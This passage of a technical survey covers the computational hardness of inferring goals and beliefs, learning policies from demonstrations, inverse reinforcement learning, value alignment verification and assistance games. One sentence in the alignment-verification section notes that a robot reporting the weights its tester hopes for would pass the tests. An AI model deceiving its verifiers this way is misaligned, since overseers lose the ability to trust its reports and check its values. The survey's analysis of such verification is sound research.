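In the first experiment, 16 participants watched dots, which they were told were intelligent aliens, move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked destinations. Each of the 99 animations paused before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each destination was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien complete up to four journeys and predicted which of two routes it would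 take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and the participants' average judgments.

| Version | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did almost as well as the best version in the first experiment because most paths pointed clearly to one destination. It failed mainly where the wall across the maze had a gap. Some aliens walked around the wall even though the gap was a shorter way to destination B. Their next steps fitted A and B equally well, so the heuristic rated them about equally likely. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as inverse planning predicts.

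These results are good evidence that people's judgments in simple mazes follow something like inverse planning. They are weaker evidence about whether the inferred goals are correct, because the correlations measure agreement with human observers. A machine that used the model would judge goals much as people do, and would share their mistakes. It would also need a way to choose between versions of the model, since the changing-goal version fitted best in two experiments and the subgoal version in the third.

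### Several goals at once

All three versions are easy to compute. With one fixed goal, a computer can score each candidate in turn. With one possible subgoal, the first maze has at most 153 × 3 = 459 pairs of subgoal and destination. With changing goals, the computer only needs a running total for each current goal, and nine multiplications per step account for every possible change. This avoids separately scoring the roughly 1.6 million sequences of goals that three destinations allow over 13 steps.

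In the thesis *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel (2010) argues that these versions are tractable but too specific, because people often pursue several goals at once. For example, a mother who sees her son reject a sour apple and then eat a candy bar infers that he is hungry and also wants something sweet. The thesis was a forerunner of the journal article *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013).

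In the generalized problem, each candidate goal is a separate variable that can be true or false. At each moment, the action depends on the current state and on some of the goals, and the next state depends on the current state and the action. The task is to find the most probable combination of goals given all the states and actions.

As with the pizza toppings, each additional goal doubles the number of combinations. Ten yes-or-no goals have 1,024, and 40 have about 1.1 trillion.

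Blokpoel shows that this version is intractable, and a reduction from 3-SAT shows why. Suppose a party guest enters the kitchen only if she wants food, wants company or does not want quiet. Those three conditions form a 3-SAT clause about her goals, and if she enters, at least one of them must be true. Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into a list of such rules, with one observed action for each clause. A combination of goals then has a probability above zero only if it satisfies every clause. An observer who could always find the most probable combination quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Each action here depends on only three goals, so limiting each action to three goals is not enough to make the problem tractable.

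Inferring a person's goals from their actions is tractable when there are few candidate goals. The observer can take each combination of goals, start with its prior probability and multiply by the probability of each observed action given that combination. Ten goals have 1,024 possible combinations, so with 20 actions this takes about 20,000 multiplications. *Intentional communication* (van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) describes this result and also finds the problem tractable when the most probable combination has a high probability.

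The second result needs qualifying, because a combination of goals can be hard to find even when the guest's actions make it certain. If the 3-SAT formula behind her actions has exactly one solution, the matching combination has a probability of 1 given what she did, since no other combination could have produced her behavior. Yet finding that solution is still intractable under standard assumptions. The search is easier if the combination was already probable before the observer saw anything. At most 20 combinations can each have a prior probability of 5% or more, and if the goals are independent, a search that decides one goal at a time and drops every branch below 5% will find them quickly. With 40 goals, however, a combination reaches 5% only if the observer can predict each goal in advance with about 93% confidence on average.

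It also matters whether a person has few possible goals or pursues only a few out of many. If she has exactly two of 40 possible goals, there are only 780 pairs to check. But with h goals out of m, the number of combinations grows roughly as m^h, so the exponent increases with h. Suppose each observed action rules out one pair of goals, as ordering a salad might rule out wanting both a large meal and a hot one. Finding h goals compatible with all the actions is then the Independent Set problem, which is W[1]-complete. So if the list of possible goals is long, knowing that people pursue few at a time is not enough for a fixed-parameter algorithm.

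A short list makes the search fast but might not contain the true goal. If the woman in the street example is walking to an unlisted bus stop beyond the library, the calculation still gives the library 93%, because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 100%. The tractability result therefore means that a machine can find the best explanation on its list, but it doesn't guarantee that the list includes the true goal.

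*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) examines how people come up with candidate goals when there are too many to list. Participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which word the person was spelling. The proposed model uses cues in the scene to suggest a few words, then checks them by inverse planning. It predicted people's guesses better than cues alone or exact inference over hundreds of words, and was about as accurate as exact inference with a fraction of the computation. It also reproduced the mistakes people make when early cues are misleading. A machine could save computation in the same way, but it would miss the true goal if the cues never suggested it.

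### Acting so that others can read one's intention

A person who wants to be understood can choose actions that make the inference easier. Van Rooij and colleagues extend inverse planning to this case. In their example, a driver signals to another driver at night that his lights are off. Conveying this message is her communicative goal, while driving safely and staying on her route are her instrumental goals. The receiver has to infer the sender's communicative goals from her actions. The sender has to find actions that achieve her instrumental goals and also lead the receiver to the right message. Both problems are NP-hard.

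The receiver's problem is tractable if the sender has few possible communicative goals and few possible instrumental goals. Few communicative goals are not enough, because the receiver has to judge each possible message against every combination of instrumental goals the sender may have. With one possible message and 40 possible instrumental goals, there can be a trillion such combinations. This difficulty disappears if the sender does nothing else while she communicates. Van Rooij and colleagues report that the problem is also tractable with few instrumental goals and a highly probable message, although the qualification about high probability applies here too.

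In this model, the sender's problem requires stronger restrictions than the receiver's. Having few goals of both kinds does not make it tractable, because she also has to choose among sequences of actions. If she has four options at each step, there are 4,096 sequences of six steps and about a trillion of 20. Her problem becomes tractable if the sequence is also short, because she can then go through every sequence and work out how the receiver would interpret it. With ten possible goals in total and six steps, this takes about four million evaluations.

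The analysis supports designing assistants to infer people's intentions from short signals that serve no other purpose, such as a spoken request or a dedicated gesture. It does not show that people can choose signals a machine will read correctly. The model assumes that the sender and receiver agree on which goals are possible and how goals influence actions, and that the receiver sees every relevant action and state. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that their tractability results depend heavily on the last assumption. They suggest an experiment in which people communicate without a shared language while experimenters vary the number of goals and actions. If people use the algorithms behind these results, they should become slower or make more errors as those numbers grow.

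### Reasoning about what others believe

The maze experiments assume that the person knows the environment. But a man may walk to the fridge for milk without knowing that there is none. An observer who assumes he knows will wrongly rule out milk as his goal, so inferring a person's goals often requires tracking their beliefs as well.

In the model of this task that van de Pol and colleagues proved PSPACE-complete, the observer starts with a set of situations that might be real and a record of which situations each person considers possible. An action can consist of several possible events that some people cannot tell apart. If Ann looks at her phone during a meeting and nobody else can see whether she has read a message, the two possible events are that she read it and that she did not. To update the model, the observer combines every possible situation with every event that could happen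 in it. The observer must then determine whether a statement such as "Ben believes that Ann knows about the delay" is true after a series of actions.

They tested seven parameters: the numbers of people, basic facts and actions, the number of events per action, the length of the conditions under which an event can occur, the length of the statement, and the number of beliefs nested inside one another. They found only one small set that makes the problem tractable, the number of actions together with the number of events per action. Neither is enough alone. Each action can multiply the number of possible situations by the number of its events, so ten actions like Ann's can multiply it by 1,024, and 40 by about a trillion. It is still unknown whether two other combinations, which include neither the nesting depth nor the number of events per action, make the problem tractable.

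The problem is NP-hard even if the statement contains no belief about another belief, and it is tractable however deeply beliefs are nested when there are few actions with few events each. The analysis therefore does not support what cognitive scientists often suspect, that nesting, as in "I think that you think that I think", makes such reasoning intractable. People do struggle with deeply nested beliefs, but the reason may be limited working memory, which affects them even on computationally easy problems.

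A machine could therefore track beliefs through a short series of actions, even if people reason several levels deep about one another. A long series of partly hidden actions is a bigger problem than the depth of reasoning. Whether such series are rare in everyday life is unknown. One formal version of a standard psychological test of false beliefs needed at most four events per action, but van de Pol and colleagues warn that laboratory tasks may be simpler than real situations.

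The model also assumes that beliefs are known, and it does not infer anyone's goals. To understand the man at the fridge, a machine may have to infer both what he wants and what he believes from the same few steps. This is at least as hard as inferring his goals when his beliefs are known, and a short list of possible goals is no longer enough to make the problem tractable if the list of possible beliefs is long.

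## Learning a policy from demonstrations

An assistant can also copy what people do without working out what they want. To do this, it needs a *policy*, which assigns an action to each situation. Learning from demonstration means deriving a policy from examples of someone doing a task. Many robots learn this way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats training a language model to predict the next word of human text as a special case. Wareham asked when a computer can find a suitable policy quickly and reliably.

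### Policies as lists of rules

In Wareham's model, a robot senses a fixed list of features, and a state is the set of features present at a given moment. In his example, the weather can be rainy, cold, sunny or windy, in any combination, and the robot can put on a raincoat, a sweater, sunglasses or a wingsuit. A positive demonstration is a series of states, each paired with the right action. A negative demonstration pairs states with actions that the robot must not take in them.

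A policy is a list of rules such as "if it is rainy, wear a raincoat". A rule applies whenever all of its trigger features are present. If no rule applies, the robot does nothing. If several rules apply in a demonstrated state, they must all prescribe the same action.

Suppose a demonstrator wears a raincoat when it is rainy and windy, a wingsuit when it is cold and windy, and a sweater when it is sunny. A policy with the rules "if rainy, wear a raincoat" and "if windy, wear a wingsuit" does not fit these demonstrations, because the two rules give different outfits when it is rainy and windy. A policy with the rules "if rainy, wear a raincoat", "if cold, wear a wingsuit" and "if sunny, wear a sweater" does fit.

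Wareham defines three problems:

- **Batch learning.** Given a set of demonstrations, find a policy that fits them all, with at most t rules and at most a given number of trigger features per rule, or report that there is none.
- **Incremental learning with history.** The robot has a policy that fits the old demonstrations, and a new one arrives. Find a policy that fits old and new alike by making at most c changes. A change replaces a rule's trigger, replaces its action or deletes the rule.
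- **Incremental learning without history.** The robot no longer has the old demonstrations. The revised policy has to fit the new one and otherwise act as the old policy did in the states that its triggers describe.

The limit on the number of rules makes batch learning hard. Without any limits on the policy, the robot could turn each positive step into a rule with every feature of that state as its trigger. This policy fits the demonstrations if any policy does. But it may have thousands of rules, and it acts only in states that have every feature of some demonstrated state.

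### From monitored agents to rules

Wareham proves that all three problems are NP-hard by reductions from Dominating Set, the task of choosing k agents to monitor so that every agent is monitored or in contact with a monitored one. Suppose five agents stand in a row, each exchanges messages only with its neighbors, and the team can monitor two. The reduction creates one feature and one demonstrated state for each agent. An agent's state contains its own feature and those of its contacts. Every demonstration shows the same action, say ringing a bell, and the policy may have two rules, each with one trigger feature.

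| Agent | Features present in its state | Applies: "if 2, ring" | Applies: "if 4, ring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | yes | no |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | yes | no |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | no | yes |
| 5 | 4, 5 | no | yes |

The rule "if 2, ring" applies in the states of agents 1, 2 and 3, the same agents that monitoring agent 2 would cover. Two rules therefore fit all the demonstrations if and only if the corresponding two agents form a dominating set, as agents 2 and 4 do. The same construction works for any graph, so a fast algorithm for batch learning would solve Dominating Set quickly.

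The robot in this example only has to find a few features that between them cover every state, and this is already NP-hard. There is only one action, each demonstration is a single step, and each rule has one trigger, so the robot doesn't have to choose between actions, interpret sequences or consider combinations of features. The problem stays NP-hard if the steps are combined into one long demonstration, because the policy has no memory. It also stays NP-hard if each state has at most four features, because Dominating Set is NP-hard even when each agent has at most three contacts.

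(The reduction assumes that every rule has at least one trigger feature, since otherwise the single rule "always ring" would fit. One negative demonstration that forbids ringing when no feature is present would exclude that rule.)

Starting from a policy that already works does not make the problem easier. Suppose every state above also contains a feature x, and the robot's policy relies on the rule "if x, ring", which fits every demonstration. Then a teacher adds that the robot must not ring when x is the only feature present. The robot has to drop this rule and find a few other features that cover all the states, which is again the Dominating Set problem.

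Wareham also rules out several weaker kinds of success for all three problems:

- Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is right on all but a polynomial number of the inputs of each size.
- Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy whose number of rules is within a constant factor of the minimum.
- If P ≠ NP, and if randomness does not let polynomial-time algorithms solve more problems (the conjecture P = BPP), no randomized polynomial-time algorithm is right with a probability of at least two-thirds on every input.

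These results do not rule out an algorithm that fails on 1% of inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. They also allow a guarantee that weakens slowly as the number of steps grows. If all demonstrations are positive and each rule has one trigger, the robot can repeatedly add the valid rule that covers the most uncovered steps. By a standard bound, this method uses at most about 7.5 times the minimum number of rules for 1,000 steps.

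### Which restrictions help

Wareham's seven parameters for batch learning describe the environment (the numbers of features and actions), the demonstrations (their number, their length and the number of features per state) and the policy (the numbers of rules and of triggers per rule). His proofs settle whether learning is tractable for just over half of the 127 combinations of these parameters. Three short arguments that are not in his paper show that it is tractable for all the others.

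Batch learning is tractable if the robot has few features in total, even if every other parameter is large. Having few actions or few triggers per rule never affects whether it is tractable. For cases where the total number of features is large, the table shows whether batch learning is tractable under each combination of the remaining four parameters.

| Small parameters | Many long demonstrations | Few demonstrations | Short demonstrations | Few and short demonstrations |
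|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the others | NP-hard | intractable | intractable | tractable |
| Rules | intractable | intractable | intractable | tractable |
| Features per state | intractable | intractable | intractable | tractable |
| Rules and features per state | tractable | tractable | tractable | tractable |

The intractable entries in the "Rules" row assume FPT ≠ W[1], and the other intractable entries assume only P ≠ NP.

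**Few features in total.** Wareham's algorithm lists every possible policy and tests each one. The four weather features and four actions allow 60 rules and 523,685 policies with one to four rules. With ten features, there are about 12 trillion such policies, so the algorithm is practical only for very simple robots. Wareham also assumes few actions, but this is unnecessary because few features allow few possible states, and only actions demonstrated in one of those states can matter.

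**Few and short demonstrations.** Wareham proves this case tractable if there are also few actions and few features per state, because the demonstrations then mention few features altogether. He calls it a very important open question how many of these four conditions are necessary. Batch learning requires only that the demonstrations be few and short. Features that occur in exactly the same steps are interchangeable, so the robot can keep one of each kind. Ten steps can distinguish at most 1,023 kinds, even if the robot has a million sensors. Both conditions are necessary because a single long demonstration can contain a hard problem, and so can many short ones.

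**When the policy has few rules and each state has few features**, a search tree works, much as it does for Vertex Cover. The search picks a positive step that no rule covers yet. Some rule must cover that step. The step determines the rule's action, and the trigger must be a nonempty subset of the features present. Four features give 15 possible triggers, so a search for four rules has at most 15^4 = 50,625 branches, however many features the robot can sense.

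Designers of learning robots usually want to use few demonstrations, but this saves no computation unless the demonstrations are also short. Learning is computationally manageable for a robot with thousands of sensors if only a few are active at a time and a short policy is enough for the task.

Wareham shows that limiting the number of changes does not help with incremental learning with history, even if the policy also has few rules. He leaves open whether such a limit helps when learning without history.

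Programs also find minimum-size rule sets for real data, even though the problem is NP-hard. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that first lists candidate rules and then solves a covering problem to choose among them. On a wide range of public data sets, this method worked better than earlier ones, which translated the whole task into a satisfiability problem.

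### Policies that need not be short

Wareham's hardness results also apply to any richer model that includes his as a special case, but his algorithms might not. He describes the analysis as merely suggestive for robots with continuous movements or other kinds of policy.

Some other kinds of policy are easier to learn. Rohatgi and colleagues consider policies that weight every feature and choose each action with a probability that depends on the weighted sum. If the demonstrator follows such a policy and the weights are not too large, a standard method learns it in polynomial time. This is consistent with Wareham's result because a weighted policy can give every feature a small weight and need not select a few.

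If no policy of this form matches the demonstrator exactly, the learner should instead come close to the best policy of the form. The standard method's error can exceed that policy's error by a factor that grows with the length of the task. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the demonstrations contain enough information to keep this factor constant. But assuming that learning parities with noise, a problem from cryptography, is hard, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the factor from growing substantially. With two possible actions, an algorithm can divide the factor by any chosen constant K, but K appears in the exponent of its running time.

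A learned policy also has to work in new situations, but Wareham only requires it to fit the given demonstrations. Fitting them is usually enough if the demonstrator follows a short policy and the demonstrated steps are a random sample of situations. For example, with 1,000 features, four actions and policies of up to four single-trigger rules, a standard bound shows with 95% confidence that any policy fitting about 330 random steps will act correctly in at least 90% of new situations from the same source. Computing time therefore limits learning more than the amount of data does.

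Finding a short policy remains hard when the learner only has to be right most of the time. For a single action, Wareham's policy is an "or" of "ands". For example, it might ring the bell if one set of features is all present or if another set is. *A Parameterized Theory of PAC Learning* (2023) proves that learning such formulas from random examples is not fixed-parameter tractable in the length of the "ands" unless FPT = W[2]. When the parameter is the number of "ands", even an algorithm with that number in the exponent of its running time would imply P = NP. The paper's formulas may also contain "not", which Wareham's triggers cannot.

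*Consistency-Checking Problems* (2023) traces lower bounds of this kind to the problem of finding a formula that fits given examples, as batch learning requires. These bounds typically apply only if the learner must answer with a formula of the same form. A formula with three "ands" is NP-hard to learn in that form, but it can be learned in polynomial time if the learner may answer with a different type of formula. An overseer who wants a short list of rules to read may therefore need more computation to get one.

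### Demonstrators who make mistakes or answer questions

Demonstrators make mistakes, and allowing for those mistakes can make an easy problem hard. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (Gahlawat and Zehavi, 2025) studies the related problem of finding a small decision tree that classifies examples. This problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the tree is small and any two examples with different labels differ in few features. If the tree may misclassify some examples, the problem is W[1]-hard even under these restrictions. It becomes fixed-parameter tractable again if the number of permitted errors is also small.

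The same happens in Wareham's model when there are few rules and few features per state. If the policy may ignore some steps, the task includes the problem of choosing k agents to cover as many channels as possible. That problem is W[1]-hard, although the problem of covering every channel is not. If the policy may ignore only a few steps, the search tree still works, with "ignore this step" as an additional branch.

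Noise can also greatly increase the amount of data a learner needs. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an expert whose action is replaced by noise with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 10%, only about one in 38,000 demonstrations of 100 steps is free of noise. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the length of the task if the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. If the learner can instead act and ask the same noisy expert what to do in each state it reaches, the number grows only polynomially. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics, their method of asking the expert did much better than learning from recordings when the expert was very noisy.

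Asking questions also helps a learner cover situations that the demonstrations miss. A robot that makes a small error may end up in a state that no demonstration includes, so the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success at the task. It is less clear whether questions reduce computing time as well as data. Wareham lists interactive teachers as a subject for future analysis, and Rohatgi and colleagues ask whether interaction could avoid their computational barrier.

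Wareham's policies also have no memory, whereas a person's next action may depend on everything that has happened so far. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) shows that reproducing such behavior can take an exponential number of demonstrations. With 11 states and seven steps, 999,999 can be too few. But a learner may not have to reproduce everything the demonstrator does. If a question has many correct answers, the learner needs to give only one of them. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) therefore makes assumptions about which answers are correct, but not about how the demonstrator chooses among them.

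Learning by trial and error, without a demonstrator, can also be intractable. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) proves that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even if the long-run value of every policy in a given set is a weighted sum of known features. Another theorem gives a lower bound for policies that choose actions at random, but it assumes a randomized version of ETH. Now that ETH is known to be false, so is the randomized version, and the theorem no longer establishes the bound.

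## Inferring and checking a reward made of a few features

A robot that copies a driver's route through one city cannot drive her through another, but it could plan new routes if it had learned that she minds delays more than tolls. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of finding a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The search covers every possible assignment of rewards to states, rather than a list of candidate goals as in inverse planning.

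### Which rewards explain a policy

In the simplest case, the observer knows the person's whole policy and the world model, which has a finite list of states. Each state has an unknown reward, and a reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its full amount, where γ is less than 1. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives Ng and Russell's condition for a list of rewards R to explain the policy:

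(P − Q)(I − γP)^(−1) R ≥ 0

P is a table of the probabilities of moving between states when the person acts as observed. Q is the same table for an alternative action, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP)^(−1) R lists the long-run value of each state under the observed policy. The condition therefore means that, in every state, the observed action leads to states at least as valuable on average as those the alternative leads to. It has to hold for every alternative action. If deviating once never helps, deviating repeatedly doesn't help either, so the policy is optimal.

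Suppose a woman can go to the kitchen or the study at every step, and always goes to the study. The condition then requires only that the study's reward be at least as high as the kitchen's.

Because the condition is linear in R, a linear program can find a solution in time polynomial in the number of states. With 1,000 states and five actions, the program has 1,000 unknowns and 4,000 inequalities, which is easy for a computer. R = 0 is always a solution, since a person with no preferences could follow any policy, so Ng and Russell need a rule for choosing among solutions. According to Martin's lecture slides, they prefer small rewards that make the observed actions better than the next-best ones by a wide margin.

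### The size of the world model

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Thirty yes-or-no variables, such as whether each of 30 lights is on, give about a billion states, and the table P then has about 10^18 entries. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies AI assistants in a version of the game Minecraft where each of 1,100 positions holds one of ten types of block, which allows 10^1100 arrangements.

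For large worlds, Ng and Russell use only a sample of the states and assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. This shrinks the linear program, but its solution only has to fit the sampled states.

Checking a proposed reward can still be hard when the world is described by its variables instead of a list of its states. If the variables are yes-or-no, deciding whether any series of actions leads to a given goal is PSPACE-complete. Suppose a man stands still, and the proposed reward is given only for reaching a certain goal. This reward explains his behavior exactly when he cannot reach the goal, so checking it is as hard as deciding whether he can. The reward has only one feature, whether he is at the goal, so having few features is not enough to make inverse reinforcement learning tractable when the world model is large.

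### How often a learner can surprise its human

Using only a few features limits how much a person has to tell the learner. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the value of a plan is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. A person who chooses one plan over another reveals that her weights give the chosen plan the higher value, which confines the weights to one side of a flat boundary.

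*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses this to limit how often a learner can surprise a person. The person has the same hidden weights in every task, and each task adds a known reward, such as payment for a delivery. The learner proposes a policy, and if it is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates what she would have done.

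Suppose a self-driving taxi is given all fares and tolls but not how much its passenger dislikes delays and motorways. It assumes that a minute of either costs her between $0 and $1, so her two weights are a point in a square of area 1. In fact, a minute of delay costs her 80 cents and a minute on the motorway 10 cents. The taxi acts as if her weights were at the center of gravity of the region not yet ruled out, and she corrects it whenever its choice costs her more than 40 cents.

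| Choice on offer | Taxi's estimate (delay, motorway) | Taxi's choice | Her correction | What the taxi learns | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 8 minutes with 10 more minutes of motorway | 50¢, 50¢ | Back roads | Motorway | 8 × delay ≥ 10 × motorway | 0.40 |
| Save 5 minutes for a $3.50 toll | 67¢, 27¢ | No toll | Toll | Delay ≥ 70¢ | 0.20 |
| Avoid 8 minutes of motorway for $2 | 86¢, 34¢ | Pay | Don't pay | Motorway ≤ 25¢ | 0.08 |

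After three corrections, the taxi's estimate is 85 cents for delay and 12.5 cents for the motorway.

With many features, the exact center of gravity is intractable to compute. Amin and colleagues instead enclose the remaining region in the smallest possible ellipsoid and act on its center. Each surprise shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). That is 15% for two features but only 0.5% for 100. The ellipsoid always contains a small region around the true weights, so the shrinking has to stop, and the number of surprises is at most

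2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε).

With weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, this gives 48 surprises for two features, about 1,060 for ten and 121,000 for 100. An adversary who picks the tasks can force any learner into on the order of d · log(1/ε) surprises. If the learner picks the tasks, it can identify the reward of every state from on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations. It designs tasks in which a single demonstration reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question about each state, and runs a binary search for every state's reward at once.

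When rewards depend on d features, the bound on surprises does not depend on the number of states, but the amount of computation does, because the learner must find the best plan for its estimated weights in every task.

### Limiting the total loss

Newer results limit the learner's total loss instead of its number of surprises. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one an experienced doctor chooses. The doctor weighs d attributes of each treatment, but the resident never learns the weights or how much worse a recommendation was than the doctor's choice. For earlier efficient methods, the bound on total loss grew with the number of patients. Cai and colleagues prove that the resident's total loss can stay below about 21d however many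 patients there are, on a scale where the loss from a single recommendation is at most 2.

Their algorithm keeps an estimate of the weights and a record of how much it has learned in each direction. After a wrong recommendation, it moves the estimate a long way in directions it has hardly explored and only a little in others. Updating the estimate takes on the order of d^2 steps per patient. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from a single prompt.

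The doctor's choices need not be perfect, as long as each is at least as good as the resident's by the doctor's own standards. If some are worse, the guarantee in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, 2025) weakens by a term that grows with the square root of the doctor's total error.

The best possible bound is proportional to √d. Sakaue (2026) achieves it in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, but it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can do so. The constant in his proof, which he did not try to reduce, is about two million, so his bound is lower than 21d only when there are more than ten billion features.

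A finite total loss still allows infinitely many small mistakes. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) guarantees a finite number of mistakes if the options are lists of whole numbers, such as how many of each item to buy.

Cai and colleagues' method also has to find the best treatment for each patient under the current estimate. This is easy when there are only a few treatments, but if the options are all the plans in a large world model, finding the best one is the intractable planning problem again.

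### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two options than to demonstrate the best one, and developers train language models on such comparisons. In the usual statistical model, people choose the higher-reward option more reliably when the difference in reward is larger. With d features and n comparisons, the best achievable error is known to be proportional to d/n. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) proves that if only k of the features matter, the error falls to k · log(d/k)/n, even if nobody knows beforehand which ones matter. If ten out of 1,000 features matter, this reduces the number of comparisons needed for a given error by a factor of about 22, ignoring constants.

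The estimator that achieves this rate is intractable in general. The obvious way to compute it tries every set of ten features, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 of these. A tractable alternative penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. In this example it needs about 1.5 times as many comparisons as the exact search, if the compared options differ in sufficiently varied ways. In experiments on artificial data and on data for aligning language models, methods that exploited sparsity needed fewer comparisons than standard ones.

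The choice of comparisons matters too. The bound in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) is weaker when options are close in reward and when the comparisons connect them poorly. For example, if reviewers compare medical answers only with other medical answers, and legal answers only with other legal ones, their choices may be little help in ranking a medical answer against a legal one.

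### Testing whether an agent shares a person's values

An overseer may only need to check whether an agent's reward is acceptable, not learn the reward itself. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) ask how few questions this check needs. They call a robot exactly aligned with a person if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the person's. In the basic case, the person knows the weights in her own reward, the robot is rational, and both rewards use the same d features.

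To build the test, the tester works out the person's optimal policy and then calculates, for each state, how the expected feature totals differ between an optimal action and a worse one. The robot passes if its weights give every such difference a positive score. A score of zero fails because a robot that is indifferent to everything might not follow the right policy. Once the test is built, the tester can check any number of robots without solving the planning problem again.

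| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| The reward it gives a state | At most d |
| The long-run value it gives a state or action | At most d(m + 1), where m is the largest number of states that can follow an action |
| Which of two courses of action it prefers | For random pairs, a number that grows logarithmically with the desired precision |
| What it does in a state | No number is enough for exact verification |

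With ten features and at most four possible next states, ten questions about rewards or 50 about values are enough to check the robot's reward. In one small grid world with a goal, land and water, two comparisons were enough. The first checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over land, and the second that it prefers land to water. Observing the robot's actions is not enough, because it might act differently the next time it is in the same state.

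Brown and colleagues also used a driving simulator to test the harder case in which the person cannot state her weights. They built the tests from her answers to comparison questions. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them had only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%.

They also prove that two questions can verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards. But the tester has to be able to build any environment, and the answer to each question is a complete policy, which lists about a billion actions when 30 yes-or-no variables describe the state.

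All the exact tests assume that the robot answers truthfully. A robot that reports the weights its tester hopes for would pass.

### Assistance games

A robot can learn the reward while acting on it, rather than learning it first. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. This gives the robot a reason to watch the human, and the human a reason to act in ways that teach the robot.

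Solving the game means finding the best pair of policies. The 2016 paper reduces this to a partially observed planning problem, in which a single planner can't see part of the state, here the human's reward. At each step, the planner picks an action for the robot and a rule that gives the human's action for every reward she might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the human and the robot cook a meal, and each can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. The planner has 4^2 × 4 = 64 options at each step if there are two possible recipes, and about four million if there are ten.

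Malik and colleagues reduce this to the robot's four actions, however many recipes there are. Because the human knows everything, the planner can calculate her best action for each recipe directly once it has fixed how the robot will respond to each of her actions. The method also works for an imperfect human, as long as the planner is given a correct model of how the value of each action affects the probability that she takes it. It does not make the whole problem tractable, because partially observed planning is PSPACE-complete in general for a limited number of steps and undecidable without a limit.

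**Goals that one action reveals.** The problem becomes much easier if the human can reveal her goal in a single step. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with two block shapes. A person who wants shape A has to place a block on the side, while a person who wants shape B can place it on the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief in A and sees a block placed on the side. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning raises this belief only to 40%, so the robot builds B. Placing the block on top would not help either, so a person who wants A cannot stop the robot from building B.

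Their robot instead assumes that the person chooses actions to be understood. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, so the robot infers A when the block is on the side. The robot then faces an ordinary planning problem with a known goal, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this approach solves the whole game optimally. Their restriction requires a different action for each goal, so the human needs at least as many actions as there are goals. The robot may also misread a person who wants B but puts the block on the side without considering what the robot will infer.

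**Games that last one step.** *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games. In each round, the human has a preference and acts once, and the assistant responds once. The paper's polynomial-time algorithms learn to earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-complete problems quickly.

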